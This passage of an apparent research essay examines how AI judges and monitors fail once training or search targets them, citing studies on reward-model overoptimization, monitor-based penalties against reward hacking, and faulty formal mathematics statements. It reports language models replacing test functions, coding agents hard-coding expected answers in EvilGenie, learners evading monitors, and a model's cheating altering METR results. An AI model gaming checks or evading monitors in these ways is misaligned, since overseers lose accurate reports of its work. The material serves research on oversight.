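| 0 | 4 | 96 | 83% |
| 0.5 | 12 | 88 | 91% |
| 1 | 20 | 80 | 100% |

The more the judges miss the same behaviors, the better each judge looks. A third judge helps only if it catches some of what the first two missed.

Some designs avoid this by making the right verdict known in advance. In ImpossibleBench, which Gabor and colleagues discuss, the tests contradict the task, so an agent that passes them all must have broken the rules, and nobody has to notice the cheating first. *claimcheck* and *Aligning Autoresearch* do something similar by planting errors, though only of kinds that somebody has thought of. But some agents that ImpossibleBench counted as cheating had corrected a faulty test, which their users might have welcomed.

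Another option is to check every case against a reference, as Knight and Leveson did. They would still have missed a fault that all 27 programs shared with the reference program, but they point out that it would only have strengthened their conclusion. An author with a delivery robot has no reference that gives the right verdict on every run.

The author can still have people review a random sample of the runs that every judge passed. In EvilGenie, more than 400 submissions received no full review. If people had read 100 of these at random and found nothing wrong, the 95% upper bound on the share of bad submissions would have been about 3%, or roughly 13 among the rest.

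As before, the bound is only as reliable as the reviewers' judgments. A second engineer reviewing the delivery robot might overlook the blocked exit for the same reason the first did. The building's fire warden would probably notice it, and could watch the sample without knowing temporal logic.

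## What happens when the search is aimed at the judge?

All the error rates so far were measured on behaviors that nobody had selected for getting past the judge. Those rates can be badly misleading once the judge's verdict influences which behavior a solver or learner ends up with. How misleading they are depends on how the search uses the verdict.

### Filter, audit and training

A judge can filter behaviors that a search has already found. Someone discards the behaviors the judge flags, and the verdicts are not fed back into the search. The calculations for the batch of 1,000 deliveries were based on this arrangement. The judge makes both kinds of error, at about the rates measured on the test set if the batch resembles it.

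In an audit, the search looks for behaviors that the judge flags, so that people can see what might go wrong. Each result is either an unwanted behavior or a false alarm. The search can't find unwanted behaviors that the judge fails to flag. Casper and colleagues ran this kind of search by training a program to write prompts, and with the CREAK classifier it mostly found false alarms.

In training, a learner earns reward for behavior that satisfies the specification and that the judge accepts. Behavior that the judge flags becomes rarer, including wanted behavior flagged by mistake. Unwanted behavior that the judge accepts isn't penalized, and it becomes more common if it earns more reward than the alternatives.

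| Arrangement | How the search uses the verdict | Errors it collects | What the author sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | It doesn't | Both kinds, at roughly the measured rates | A smaller batch |
| Audit | It looks for flagged behaviors | False alarms | A list of objections, some of them mistaken |
| Training | It avoids flagged behaviors | Misses | A robot that the judge hardly ever flags |

False alarms in an audit waste time, but the author can inspect and dismiss each one. Misses in training are worse because nothing draws attention to them. The number of flags falls whether the robot has stopped throwing parcels or has learned to throw them in a way that the judge passes.

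### One miss in a hundred

Suppose 500 unwanted plans satisfy F delivered ∧ G ¬red, and a judge wrongly passes each of them with a probability of 1%, independently of the others. The chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%.

On average, the judge passes five of the 500 unwanted plans. If those 500 are 2% of a list of 25,000 plans that satisfy the specification, and the judge wrongly rejects 5% of the wanted plans, it also passes 23,275 wanted ones. A robot that picks at random from the plans that passed will pick an unwanted one about once in 4,700 picks.

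Now suppose the solver picks the fastest plan that the judge passes, and every unwanted plan is a throw faster than any careful delivery. The solver then picks a throw with 99.3% probability. The judge's recall is 99% in both cases.

The solver doesn't need to know how the judge works. It can try plans from fastest to slowest and stop at the first one that passes, which many engineers would call filtering. If 69 throws come before the first careful delivery, the chance of ending up with a throw is about even.

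Independent errors make things worse for the author here. If the judge's errors were perfectly correlated, so that it passed either all 500 throws or none, the chance of any throw passing would be only 1%. Real judges are somewhere in between, and a learner that finds one kind of throw the judge misses can repeat it.

### How a learned reward rises and then fails

Developers often train language models against a reward model, a network that has learned to score answers from people's choices between pairs of them. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the quality of answers changes as training raises this score. Human labels would have been too expensive, so a large "gold" reward model labelled 100,000 comparisons instead. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on most of these, optimized a language model against each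 proxy, and tracked the gold model's score.

They optimized in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest, while reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. The gold score followed a different curve in each case:

- R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling,
- R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

R is the gain in gold score over the starting model. The distance d measures how far optimization has shifted the model's answers. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The coefficient α describes the initial benefit of optimization, and β describes how strongly the curve bends down. Both are fitted to the data and can depend on the proxy's size and training data.

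Setting the slope to zero gives the distance at which the gold score peaks:

- d = α/(2β) for best-of-n sampling,
- d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning.

According to the formulas, the gain is gone at twice the peak distance for best-of-n sampling and at about 2.7 times the peak distance for reinforcement learning. Beyond that, the model is worse than it was at the start. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fit when they extended the data to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their curves bent down less.

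Random noise in the proxy doesn't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy's score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. When optimization raises the proxy's score, the share of the increase that is real is

variance of true reward / (variance of true reward + variance of noise).

If the two variances are equal, half of the improvement is real, so the true reward rises more slowly than the score but never falls. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the fall to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. Longer answers may be better within that data, for example, so the proxy learns to favor length and keeps favoring it after extra length stops helping. Similarly, if all the slow deliveries in a judge's data were late, the judge could learn that quick ones are good, and a learner trained against that judge would eventually throw the parcel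 to save time.

The experiment used GPT-3 models, which are long out of date. It also treated a gold model's verdicts as correct by definition, so it left out any mismatch between labels and intent, as the researchers acknowledge. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, so these methods don't avoid overoptimization.

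Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of more labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

Once K exceeds about log M, more optimization brings no further gain and may do harm. Extra labels help only slowly because of the logarithm. Going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by only about 25%. Aouad and colleagues derived the rule for a simplified model in which the rewards of different answers are independent, and it then closely fitted experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model.

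A judge's accuracy on fixed examples is also a poor guide to its value in training. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to write stories that a judge would prefer. Judges that wrote out their reasoning were more accurate on a fixed set of stories than judges that only gave a verdict. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the writer trained with a verdict-only judge was better at its peak. In one experiment, the writer trained with a reasoning judge reached a rating of 803 and then fell to 501, while the one trained with a verdict-only judge reached 961.

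These ratings come from another model, which agreed with Reddit users' votes on 79% of story pairs, and a limited follow-up with a different model was inconclusive. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause. The results are still a good reason for an author to test a judge in the loop where it will be used.

Several studies of robot training find that misses do more damage than false alarms. Robotics researchers call a miss a false positive, since the robot gets a reward it didn't earn. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) reports that unearned rewards hindered learning much more than withheld ones. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) found that unearned rewards were also the more common error when the rewards came from vision-language models.

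In one example from *RoboReward* (2026), Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained on robotics data, gave 5 out of 5 to a run that ended with a toy monkey held above a towel instead of clearly placed on it. Luo and colleagues' critic also rewarded attempts on the wrong drawers, and these attempts became more frequent in training.

One remedy is to raise the judge's threshold for success. *VLAW* (2026) counts a run as a success only if the judge gives "yes" a probability above 0.8. On 40 runs that the researchers labelled by hand, this greatly reduced the number of failed runs counted as successes. A stricter threshold will usually reject more real successes too, but that matters less in training than in an audit.

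### Monitors during reinforcement learning

The most detailed test of judges inside a training loop is by Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on three tasks that each had a loophole, and repeated every experiment with ten random seeds.

| Task | What earns reward | The loophole |
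|---|---|---|
| Programming problems | Passing the tests | The model can replace the test function with its own |
| Medical questions | Agreeing with a physician's answer | Agreeing with the patient's wrong guess earns half as much |
| Short biographies | Accuracy, quality and detail, with detail counting double | Invented facts count as detail |

They used two kinds of monitor. One was a language-model judge, usually Qwen3 235B, whose prompt described the task and reward hacking in general, but not the loophole. The other was an activation probe, a small classifier that reads a network's activations, the numbers its layers compute while producing an answer. The best classifier in the study by Jiang and colleagues used similar information. The main probes were trained on other datasets, such as examples of deception.

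Wong and colleagues aimed for a 5% false-alarm rate on validation data, but the actual rates varied. On held-out programming answers, the probe caught 51% of hacks with a 9.6% false-alarm rate, and the judge caught 67% with a 3.5% rate. On medical questions, the judge caught only 14% of hacks. On biographies, the judge couldn't get near the 5% target, and its false-alarm rate was 25%.

In the programming task, every run without a monitor ended in reward hacking. Most runs with a penalty for answers that a monitor flagged ended that way too. The monitors became less accurate as training went on, because the model learned to produce hacks that they didn't flag.

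The judges' accuracy before training didn't predict which would work better in training. GLM 5.1 and Qwen3 235B each caught 67% of the hacks beforehand, with similar false-alarm rates. But the model trained with GLM 5.1 as its judge solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for the one trained with Qwen3 235B.

For comparison, the researchers made artificial monitors by taking the correct labels and flipping some at random. With 70% or 90% accuracy, these did at least as well as real monitors of similar or higher accuracy. Random errors have no pattern for the model to learn, so what matters is whether hacking pays on average. Passing the tests earned 3 points, a program that compiled earned 0.5, and a flag cost 3. An honest attempt succeeded about 35% of the time. With a 90% accurate monitor, the expected rewards are

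- hacking: 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8,
- honest work: 0.35 × 3 + 0.5 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25.

By the same calculation, hacking becomes the better strategy once the judge's accuracy falls below about 82%. So a judge that makes many errors can still deter a learner from hacking if the errors are unpredictable. A solver that needs only one plan is harder to deter, because it can keep trying until the judge makes an error.

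The calculation also suggests that easier problems helped because they made honest work more rewarding. On the easiest set, only 60% of the unmonitored runs ended in hacking.

Stronger and more frequent penalties suppressed hacking better, but they could also lead the model to focus mainly on scoring well with the monitor. With the heaviest penalty, which scaled with the probe's score, the model stopped solving problems altogether in 40% of runs. Screening is a gentler option that drops flagged answers from training without penalizing them. When used with probes, screening removed the incentive that had made their readings unreliable, though some hacks still got through.

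For the other two tasks, Wong and colleagues lowered the monitors' thresholds so the monitors flagged more, and replaced hard problems with easier ones. They also combined the probes with screening and used a more capable judge. The table gives the change in the hacking rate compared with no monitor.

| Task | Monitor | Simple penalty | Improved version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | Probe | No reduction | Down 22.4 points |
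| Medical questions | Judge | Some reduction | Down 23.2 points |
| Biographies | Probe | No reduction | Down 9 points |
| Biographies | Judge | No reduction | Down 86.2 points |

The improved probe for medical questions had a false-alarm rate of 48% on held-out data. That would be far too high for an audit, but in training each false alarm only removes one answer to learn from, and performance fell by just 1.2 points.

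The improved judge for biographies eliminated hacking as the researchers defined it, but the model still made up many claims. Fact-checking supported 32% of its claims, compared with 11% without a monitor and 49% for a model trained without the loophole. The researchers conclude that no intervention fully prevented hacking without some loss of performance. They tested one small model on loopholes they already knew about, so the task was probably easier than it would be in practice.

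In one experiment, researchers used correct labels to screen out every hack in the programming task, yet hacking still took over in four of ten runs. An answer counted as a hack only if the model's own tests had let a wrong program pass. Correct programs with replaced tests stayed in training, as did failed attempts at cheating, so the model kept learning to replace tests. The delivery robot would likewise keep learning to throw if its labels counted a throw as unwanted only when something broke. In both cases the judge correctly applies a definition that is wrong.

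### Keeping one judge in reserve

Defenders of judges reply that the learner can't exploit a judge that plays no part in training. The post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* illustrates this with a man looking for a French speaker. If he stops people in the street and asks them to translate a phrase, the first person who succeeds probably speaks French. But if he first puts up a poster offering a million pounds for a translation of that phrase, people who don't speak French can look it up.

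The post also considers an objection. Suppose only 1% of the trained systems are good, and a good one is twice as likely to pass the test as a bad one. Then the share of good systems among those that pass is

(0.01 × 2) / (0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × 1) ≈ 2%.

A judge kept out of training therefore needs to be accurate, and most of the behaviors it checks must already be good. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post, adds that some measures are more useful in training than as a separate check. An author with two judges has to decide which one to train on, and that judge can then no longer serve as an independent check.

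In three of their runs, Wong and colleagues also tested three judges that had played no part in training. The training judge's accuracy had fallen by 43%, and the others' by 30%, 33% and 34%. These estimates are imprecise, and stronger judges might do better, but keeping a judge out of training evidently doesn't protect it if it shares weaknesses with the training judge. A different kind of check, such as the held-out tests in SpecBench, has a better chance of staying accurate.

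The reserved judge's approval also becomes weaker evidence the more often the judge is used. An author who retrains the robot each time the judge objects is searching by hand for a version it will approve. If every version is bad and the judge has a 1% chance of missing each one, the chance that it approves at least one of 20 versions is about 18%.

### Renewing the labels

If a judge fails because the learner has moved away from the judge's training data, people can label what the learner does now and train the judge again. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies if this happens k times over the same total distance, and if α and β stay the same:

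R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

The benefit is βd log k, so each round adds less than the one before. The second round adds 0.69βd and the fifth only 0.22βd.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tried this with small language models, using a larger model in place of human labellers. Renewal helped, and it worked best when they also kept all the old labels. For most methods the gains shrank after three rounds, and every method still showed a little overoptimization after four.

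One probe in the study by Wong and colleagues supports this reply more strongly. The researchers trained it on hacks from three unmonitored runs of the programming task. When they repeated those runs with the probe, none ended in hacking, and the probe also suppressed hacking in seven new runs. In the new runs, however, the model's activations still shifted in a way that lowered the probe's scores, so the suppression might not have lasted.

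For the delivery robot, renewal means recording the robot after training, labelling its throws as unwanted and training again. The robot may then start pushing trolleys, which would require another round. Renewal corrects an outdated judge but repeats any mistake in the labeller's instructions.

### Letting the judge rank and people decide

The most cautious response is to have the judge only rank the cases, without accepting or rejecting any, and have people review those near the top. In the batch of 1,000 deliveries, a judge with 90% recall flagged 67 runs, including 18 of the 20 unwanted ones. At two minutes each, a person can watch the flagged runs in a little over two hours, compared with 33 hours for the whole batch.

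There is little direct evidence on how well this works. Wong and colleagues had a language model read answers from training and propose features that might explain why the judge missed some hacks. The model proposed 80, and a manual review removed eight as trivial or unreasonable. This suggests that a person can clean up a model's list quickly, but nobody measured which features the model missed or whether the review was right.

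Reviewing flagged answers can also be a waste of time. In one run, a sensitive probe flagged about 60% of the answers early in training, and none of those it flagged was a hack.

The main weakness is at the bottom of the ranking, where the judge's misses are. In the original batch, only two of the 933 passed runs are unwanted, so a random sample of 100 has about a 20% chance of including at least one. If training against the judge increases misses to a tenth of the runs that pass, a random sample of 30 recordings has a 96% chance of including at least one.

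## Is there a settled intention to judge against?

In behavior E, the robot delivers the parcel two hours late. The person who wrote the specification F delivered ∧ G ¬red never mentioned a time. Suppose a colleague asks this person whether E is acceptable, and they think for a moment and say no.

Perhaps the author wanted prompt deliveries all along and failed to write this down. In that case, E was outside the intent set I before anyone saw it, and a judge that passed it made a mistake. Or perhaps the author had never considered delays. Then there was no fact about whether E belonged to I until the colleague asked, and the answer added something to the intent.

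The relocation claim depends on the first account, because a formula or a judge can be wrong about E only if the author has a view on E.

If the author's view is fixed, the verdict on E shouldn't depend on what the author has just watched, apart from random slips, but it might if the author forms the view on the spot. An experimenter could test this by showing E to some authors after ten deliveries that took five minutes, and to others after ten that never arrived. A large difference between the groups' verdicts would mean that the choice of cases had helped to set the standard.

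An author can also have settled views on some behaviors and none on others. Suppose that in a batch of 1,000 satisfying behaviors, the author would reject 20, would accept 940, and has no view on the other 40, which are all late deliveries. A judge flags 18 of the 20, 47 of the 940 and 30 of the 40. Its measured accuracy depends on what the evaluator does with the late ones:

| Late deliveries count as | Recall | Precision |
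|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | 48 of 60 (80%) | 48 of 95 (51%) |
| Wanted | 18 of 20 (90%) | 18 of 95 (19%) |
| Neither, and the evaluator drops them | 18 of 20 (90%) | 18 of 65 (28%) |

The judge flags the same behaviors in every row. Pan and colleagues took the third option when they left ambiguous policies out of their test set. This avoids inventing a view for the author, but it overstates how useful the judge will be on a batch that contains ambiguous cases.

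### Criteria that change during grading

The closest evidence on how people form such views comes from *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024), a study of people building automatic checks for language model output. Participants graded some outputs, and a tool reported how well its checks agreed with their grades. Many had little confidence in this report, mainly because they were still unsure of their own criteria while grading.

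The researchers describe a catch-22 in which people needed criteria to grade outputs, but also needed to grade outputs, and explain what was wrong with the bad ones, to find out what their criteria were. The researchers call the resulting changes "criteria drift". Five participants wanted to add a criterion when they saw a new type of bad output. One participant could refine a criterion only after grading several outputs.

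The first kind of change is consistent with a fixed intent. Someone who sees a thrown parcel for the first time and adds "no throwing" to the list may have objected to throwing all along. The participant who needed several outputs to refine a criterion is slightly better evidence for the second account, but might have been looking for the right words. A person who reversed a grade without learning anything new about the output would be clearer evidence.

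Drift in a judge's standard is a problem under either account. If a labeller passes the first 15 late deliveries and then starts rejecting them, the labels reflect two standards, and a classifier trained on them will learn a mixture. If somebody notices the change, the labeller can fix this by reviewing the early runs.

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also found that people added and refined criteria after they saw outputs. But some themes came up less often at that stage, among both domain experts and lay users. One explanation it offers is that concrete outputs narrowed people's focus and made certain criteria seem more relevant. It therefore asks how much of the change is genuine drift and how much is a response to the particular outputs they saw.

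Looking at cases can lead an author to drop criteria as well as add them. An author who would have listed emergency exits before seeing any runs may stop thinking about them after watching 30 that all end at the dock. Writing a list of objections before watching any runs, and keeping it, is an easy precaution.

If another judge chooses which runs the author watches, that judge may influence what the author ends up wanting. The author's agreement with the judge is then weaker evidence that the judge was right.

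### Users who reject every candidate

Users of PICK, the tool that narrows down candidate formulas from their verdicts on examples, sometimes eliminate every candidate. They may have misjudged an example, so Prasad and colleagues had PICK display all past verdicts together, which makes mistakes easier to spot. If no candidate was correct, users can reword the request, and PICK applies their old verdicts to the new candidates. But if users were unsure what they wanted, PICK can only alert them that something has gone wrong.

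It's hard to tell whether an author's wish is unclear or the candidate that matches it is missing. Suppose a similar tool offers the delivery author three candidates: a 30-minute deadline, a 100-minute deadline, and no deadline. The author accepts deliveries that took 110 and 120 minutes but rejects ones that took 80 and 90. Under PICK's rules, these four verdicts eliminate all three candidates, and the author looks confused. But maybe the two slower parcels arrived before the recipient needed them, and the two faster ones arrived after a meeting had started. The verdicts would then follow a sensible rule, that a parcel must arrive before the recipient needs it, which none of the candidates includes.

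The PICK studies provide little evidence about unsettled intent. The people who ended up with no access-control policy were applying a description the researchers had written, not working out their own wishes, so most of these failures were probably misjudgments.

A better argument comes from Prasad and colleagues' example of a request for a pattern that matches the countries of North America. Somebody has to decide whether to include the Caribbean. Prasad and colleagues point out that such questions "have no canonical answers". A better language model wouldn't help, because the request itself leaves the matter open. They also write that "human intent is often elastic".

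If the user has never thought about the Caribbean, whoever wrote a pattern that includes it has made a decision on the user's behalf, not an authoring error. The user may be unhappy about that decision later. A judge can't correct it by consulting the user's intent, but it can show the user a Caribbean country and ask whether it should be included.

### How a correct proof can prove the wrong thing

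Mathematics seems like a good place to find settled intentions, since mathematicians try to state problems exactly. A machine can also check almost perfectly whether a proof meets its specification. In Lean, a language for formal mathematics, both the statement of a theorem and its proof are code. A small program called the kernel checks every step of the proof and accepts it only if the steps establish the statement from the permitted axioms.

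The kernel never compares the statement with the English problem. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) stress in *From Solvers to Research*, a survey of AI in formal mathematics, that a checked proof doesn't by itself show that its statement captures the intended problem. The robot's author is in the same position. The formal statement is the specification and a proof is a behavior that satisfies it, so a correct proof of the wrong statement satisfies the specification but is unwanted.

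*Formal Conjectures* (2026) presents a public collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, including 1,642 open research problems. One of its definitions was supposed to describe polynomials whose coefficients are all odd. Lean gives a polynomial a coefficient for every power of x, and the coefficients above the highest power in use are 0. Zero is even, so no polynomial met the definition, and any claim about all such polynomials would have been vacuously true. The corrected definition requires only the coefficients up to the highest power in use to be odd.

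The project's contributors have fixed 291 faulty statements, which the paper sorts by where the fault arose:

| Where the fault arose | Type | What went wrong | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Syntactic | Lean parses the code differently from what its writer expected, for instance because of misplaced parentheses | 9 |
| Translation | Semantic | Lean's own definitions have a feature that the writer overlooked, for instance that 3 − 5 is 0 for natural numbers | 103 |
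| Translation | Misrepresentation | The writer left out a condition or used the wrong logical connective | 140 |
| Underspecified source | Implicit convention | The source leaves out a condition that experts take for granted | 23 |
| Faulty source | Reporting | The problem changed as people repeated it, often through a typo | 15 |
| Faulty source | Mathematical | The source contains a real mathematical error or clearly isn't what its author meant | 1 |

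In 252 cases (87%), the English problem was accurate and explicit, and the translation was wrong. These ordinary authoring errors support the view that there is usually a settled intention to judge against. Even where the source relied on implicit conventions, experts in the field knew what it meant.

But the table probably understates how often a problem is open to several readings, because it counts only statements that somebody recognized as faulty and fixed. Where the wording of a claim is ambiguous, the project encourages contributors to add several formal versions of it, and those don't count as faults.

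The project finds faults in several ways. People who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every contribution. Contributors add small test statements about new definitions, which would fail if a definition were wrong. Language models compare the formal statements with their sources. AlphaProof, a theorem prover from Google DeepMind, regularly tries to prove and disprove statements across the collection, and people inspect its results, most of which expose faulty statements.

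The last method works because mathematicians expect an open problem to be hard, so if a prover settles one quickly, somebody checks the statement. The delivery robot's author gets no such warning, since a plan that delivers a parcel is supposed to be easy to find.

These checks still miss some errors. An audit of 100 statements, drawn at random from those that aren't open problems, found 14 that didn't match their sources, and there may be more. Seven differed slightly in meaning but were at least as hard as the intended problem, and four were impossible to prove. Only the other three were weaker than intended, so a proof of one could be mistaken for a proof of the intended statement.

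A proof of a misstated problem can still prove the intended result. When Boris Alexeev used an AI system called Aristotle to prove Erdős Problem 124, the Lean statement contained an extra condition that nobody had intended. The proof didn't use that condition, so it also proved the intended statement.

Some systems check that a formal statement matches the intended theorem before they try to prove it. *LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of AI agents that translate research papers into Lean. One agent first compares each Lean statement with a human-supplied target theorem, looking for differences in the conditions, quantifiers, definitions and conclusion. It can report a mismatch but not edit the text. Zhang and colleagues built this step to avoid "a valid but wrong theorem". But the agent assumes the supplied theorem is correct, so it can catch errors in the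 translation but not in the theorem itself.

### What was Erdős Problem 728?

The single case in the last row of the table is a problem from the mathematician Paul Erdős, whose questions Thomas Bloom collects on a website with a discussion forum. Problem 728 concerns whole numbers a, b and n for which

a! b! divides n! (a + b − n)!

where n! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n. It asks how large the gap a + b − n can be.

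Without further conditions, this is easy. If a and b both equal n, then both expressions are n! n!, so the first divides the second, and the gap is n. An early Lean version required a and b to be larger than εn and the gap to be larger than C log n, for any positive constants ε and C. Setting a = b = n still satisfies all these conditions for any ε below 1, once n is large enough.

*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) reports that on January 4, 2026, Kevin Barreto announced a Lean proof that Aristotle had produced from an informal argument by GPT-5.2 Pro. The proof settled one version of the problem, but the wording on the website was vague, and it wasn't clear whether Erdős meant that version. The forum's participants discussed the wording and agreed to count the proof as a partial result.

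The next day, Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could extend to the version that the forum had now identified as the problem. The model answered that it could, and Aristotle produced a second formal proof on January 6. For any constants 0 < C₁ < C₂ and 0 < ε < ½, it shows that there are infinitely many triples a, b, n for which

- a! b! divides n! (a + b − n)!,
- a and b both lie between εn and (1 − ε)n,
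- the gap lies between C₁ log n and C₂ log n.

The upper limit of (1 − ε)n rules out the easy answer a = b = n. The forum then considered the problem fully resolved.

The forum may have discovered what the problem was, or it may have decided what the problem should be. *Formal Conjectures* treats the case as an error in the source, which omitted an upper bound on the gap and the requirement that ε be small. This assumes there was an intended problem that the source misstated. The evidence for such a problem is that Erdős is unlikely to have published a question with a one-line answer. That is a good reason to reject the trivial readings, but it doesn't show which of the others, if any, he intended.

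Terence Tao observed that the second proof's method works for far larger gaps, up to exp(c√log n) for some small constant c. A reader who takes "how large" to ask for the largest possible gap could therefore call the second proof a partial result too. Erdős died in 1996, so nobody can ask him whether he meant the question that way.

For Problem 918, by contrast, people could look up what was intended. The problem concerns infinite graphs, and one of its conditions says "at most" in a 1968 paper but not in a 1969 paper. AlphaProof and commenters on the website exposed the ambiguity by finding trivial solutions.

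Both accounts seem partly right about Problem 728. Erdős never wanted a one-line answer, so a formal statement that allows one contains an authoring error, which the forum corrected. When the forum chose among the harder versions, it probably decided something the source had left open. A different choice would have given the AI systems a different problem, but it may not have violated any intention.

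### Wrong proofs and unintended readings

A larger study shows how often a correct proof can answer an unintended question. Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran an AI system on hundreds of Erdős problems that the website listed as open. Experts then graded 200 of its candidate solutions. Only 13 (6.5%) were meaningfully correct, and 137 were mathematically wrong. The remaining 50 were valid arguments for a reading of the problem that Erdős hadn't intended, and many of those readings were trivial.

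If someone translated all 200 solutions into Lean, each with a formal statement that matched the system's own reading of the problem, the kernel would reject the 137 wrong proofs and accept the other 63. Meaningful solutions would rise from 6.5% of the total to about 21% of those accepted, but the other 50 accepted proofs would still answer the wrong question. A better proof checker couldn't separate those 50 from the 13 meaningful ones, because they contain no mistakes.

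The graders could separate them only by deciding what Erdős had meant. This was presumably easy when a reading made the problem trivial. The 50 are good evidence that authors often have an intention their text doesn't express. In less clear cases, the graders faced the same choice as the forum did over Problem 728.

### When cheating is a matter of definition

In EvilGenie, the coding-agent benchmark described earlier, nine of the 154 programming problems had faulty or overly strict tests. Gabor and colleagues call these problems ambiguous. In one, the program receives a number N and must find a pair of numbers with a certain property. When N is 1, any pair (A, 1) is correct, but the test accepts only (20250126, 1), which a program written without gaming the test has almost no chance of producing.

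Agents wrote expected answers into their programs far more often on these problems:

| Agent | 145 clear problems | 9 ambiguous problems |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 0.7% | 44% (4 of 9) |
| Claude Code | 2.1% | 33% (3 of 9) |
| Gemini CLI | 0% | 22% (2 of 9) |

Nine problems are too few for precise rates, but the difference is large for all three agents. Some of this may not be cheating. A program that prints (20250126, 1) when N is 1 gives a correct answer to the problem as stated, although the agent could only have taken that answer from the tests. Gabor and colleagues acknowledge that repairing such a test to accept every correct answer might be "benign or even desirable".

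Gabor and colleagues also had to decide some cases they hadn't foreseen. One problem asked for positive integers, but a faulty test expected an answer containing 0. An agent added special code to produce the expected wrong answers. The researchers labelled this reward hacking because the agent had chosen to pass the tests rather than write a correct program. GPT-5, acting as judge, hadn't seen the tests and passed the code, which may have looked like an honest mistake. The researchers call the case debatable and say their prompt didn't cover it. Like the people in the study by Shankar and colleagues, they completed their criteria after seeing an output.

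GPT-5's measured miss rate depends on their decision. GPT-5 missed two of the 12 cases of cheating that people had confirmed, or 16.7%. Both were on the problem with the test that expected a 0. If the researchers had accepted the special code, only the other ten cases would have counted as cheating, and GPT-5 would have missed none.

A label can also mark the judge wrong for flagging a program. GPT-5 flagged one that calculated the right number and then adjusted the decimal places to match the tests. Gabor and colleagues counted this as a false alarm because the program had solved the problem and changed only the format. They concede that nearly all of GPT-5's supposed errors on the ambiguous problems had a reasonable argument behind them.

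The relocation claim applies to the tests in EvilGenie. Each problem states what a correct answer is, so the tests that reject correct answers or require wrong ones contain authoring errors. The claim applies less well to GPT-5's verdicts, because nobody had settled what an agent should do when the tests contradict the problem, and so there was no intention for GPT-5 to misjudge.

The same difficulty can change a headline result. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it reported a time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted attempts in which the model cheated.

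Few people would say they wanted the model to cheat, but it remains open what the time horizon should measure. An attempt that involves cheating is a failure if the time horizon should measure how often the model delivers honest work. If it should measure what the model can do, such an attempt may provide very little information, since the model might have succeeded honestly had it tried. METR would still have to choose among the three figures even if a judge recognized every instance of cheating.
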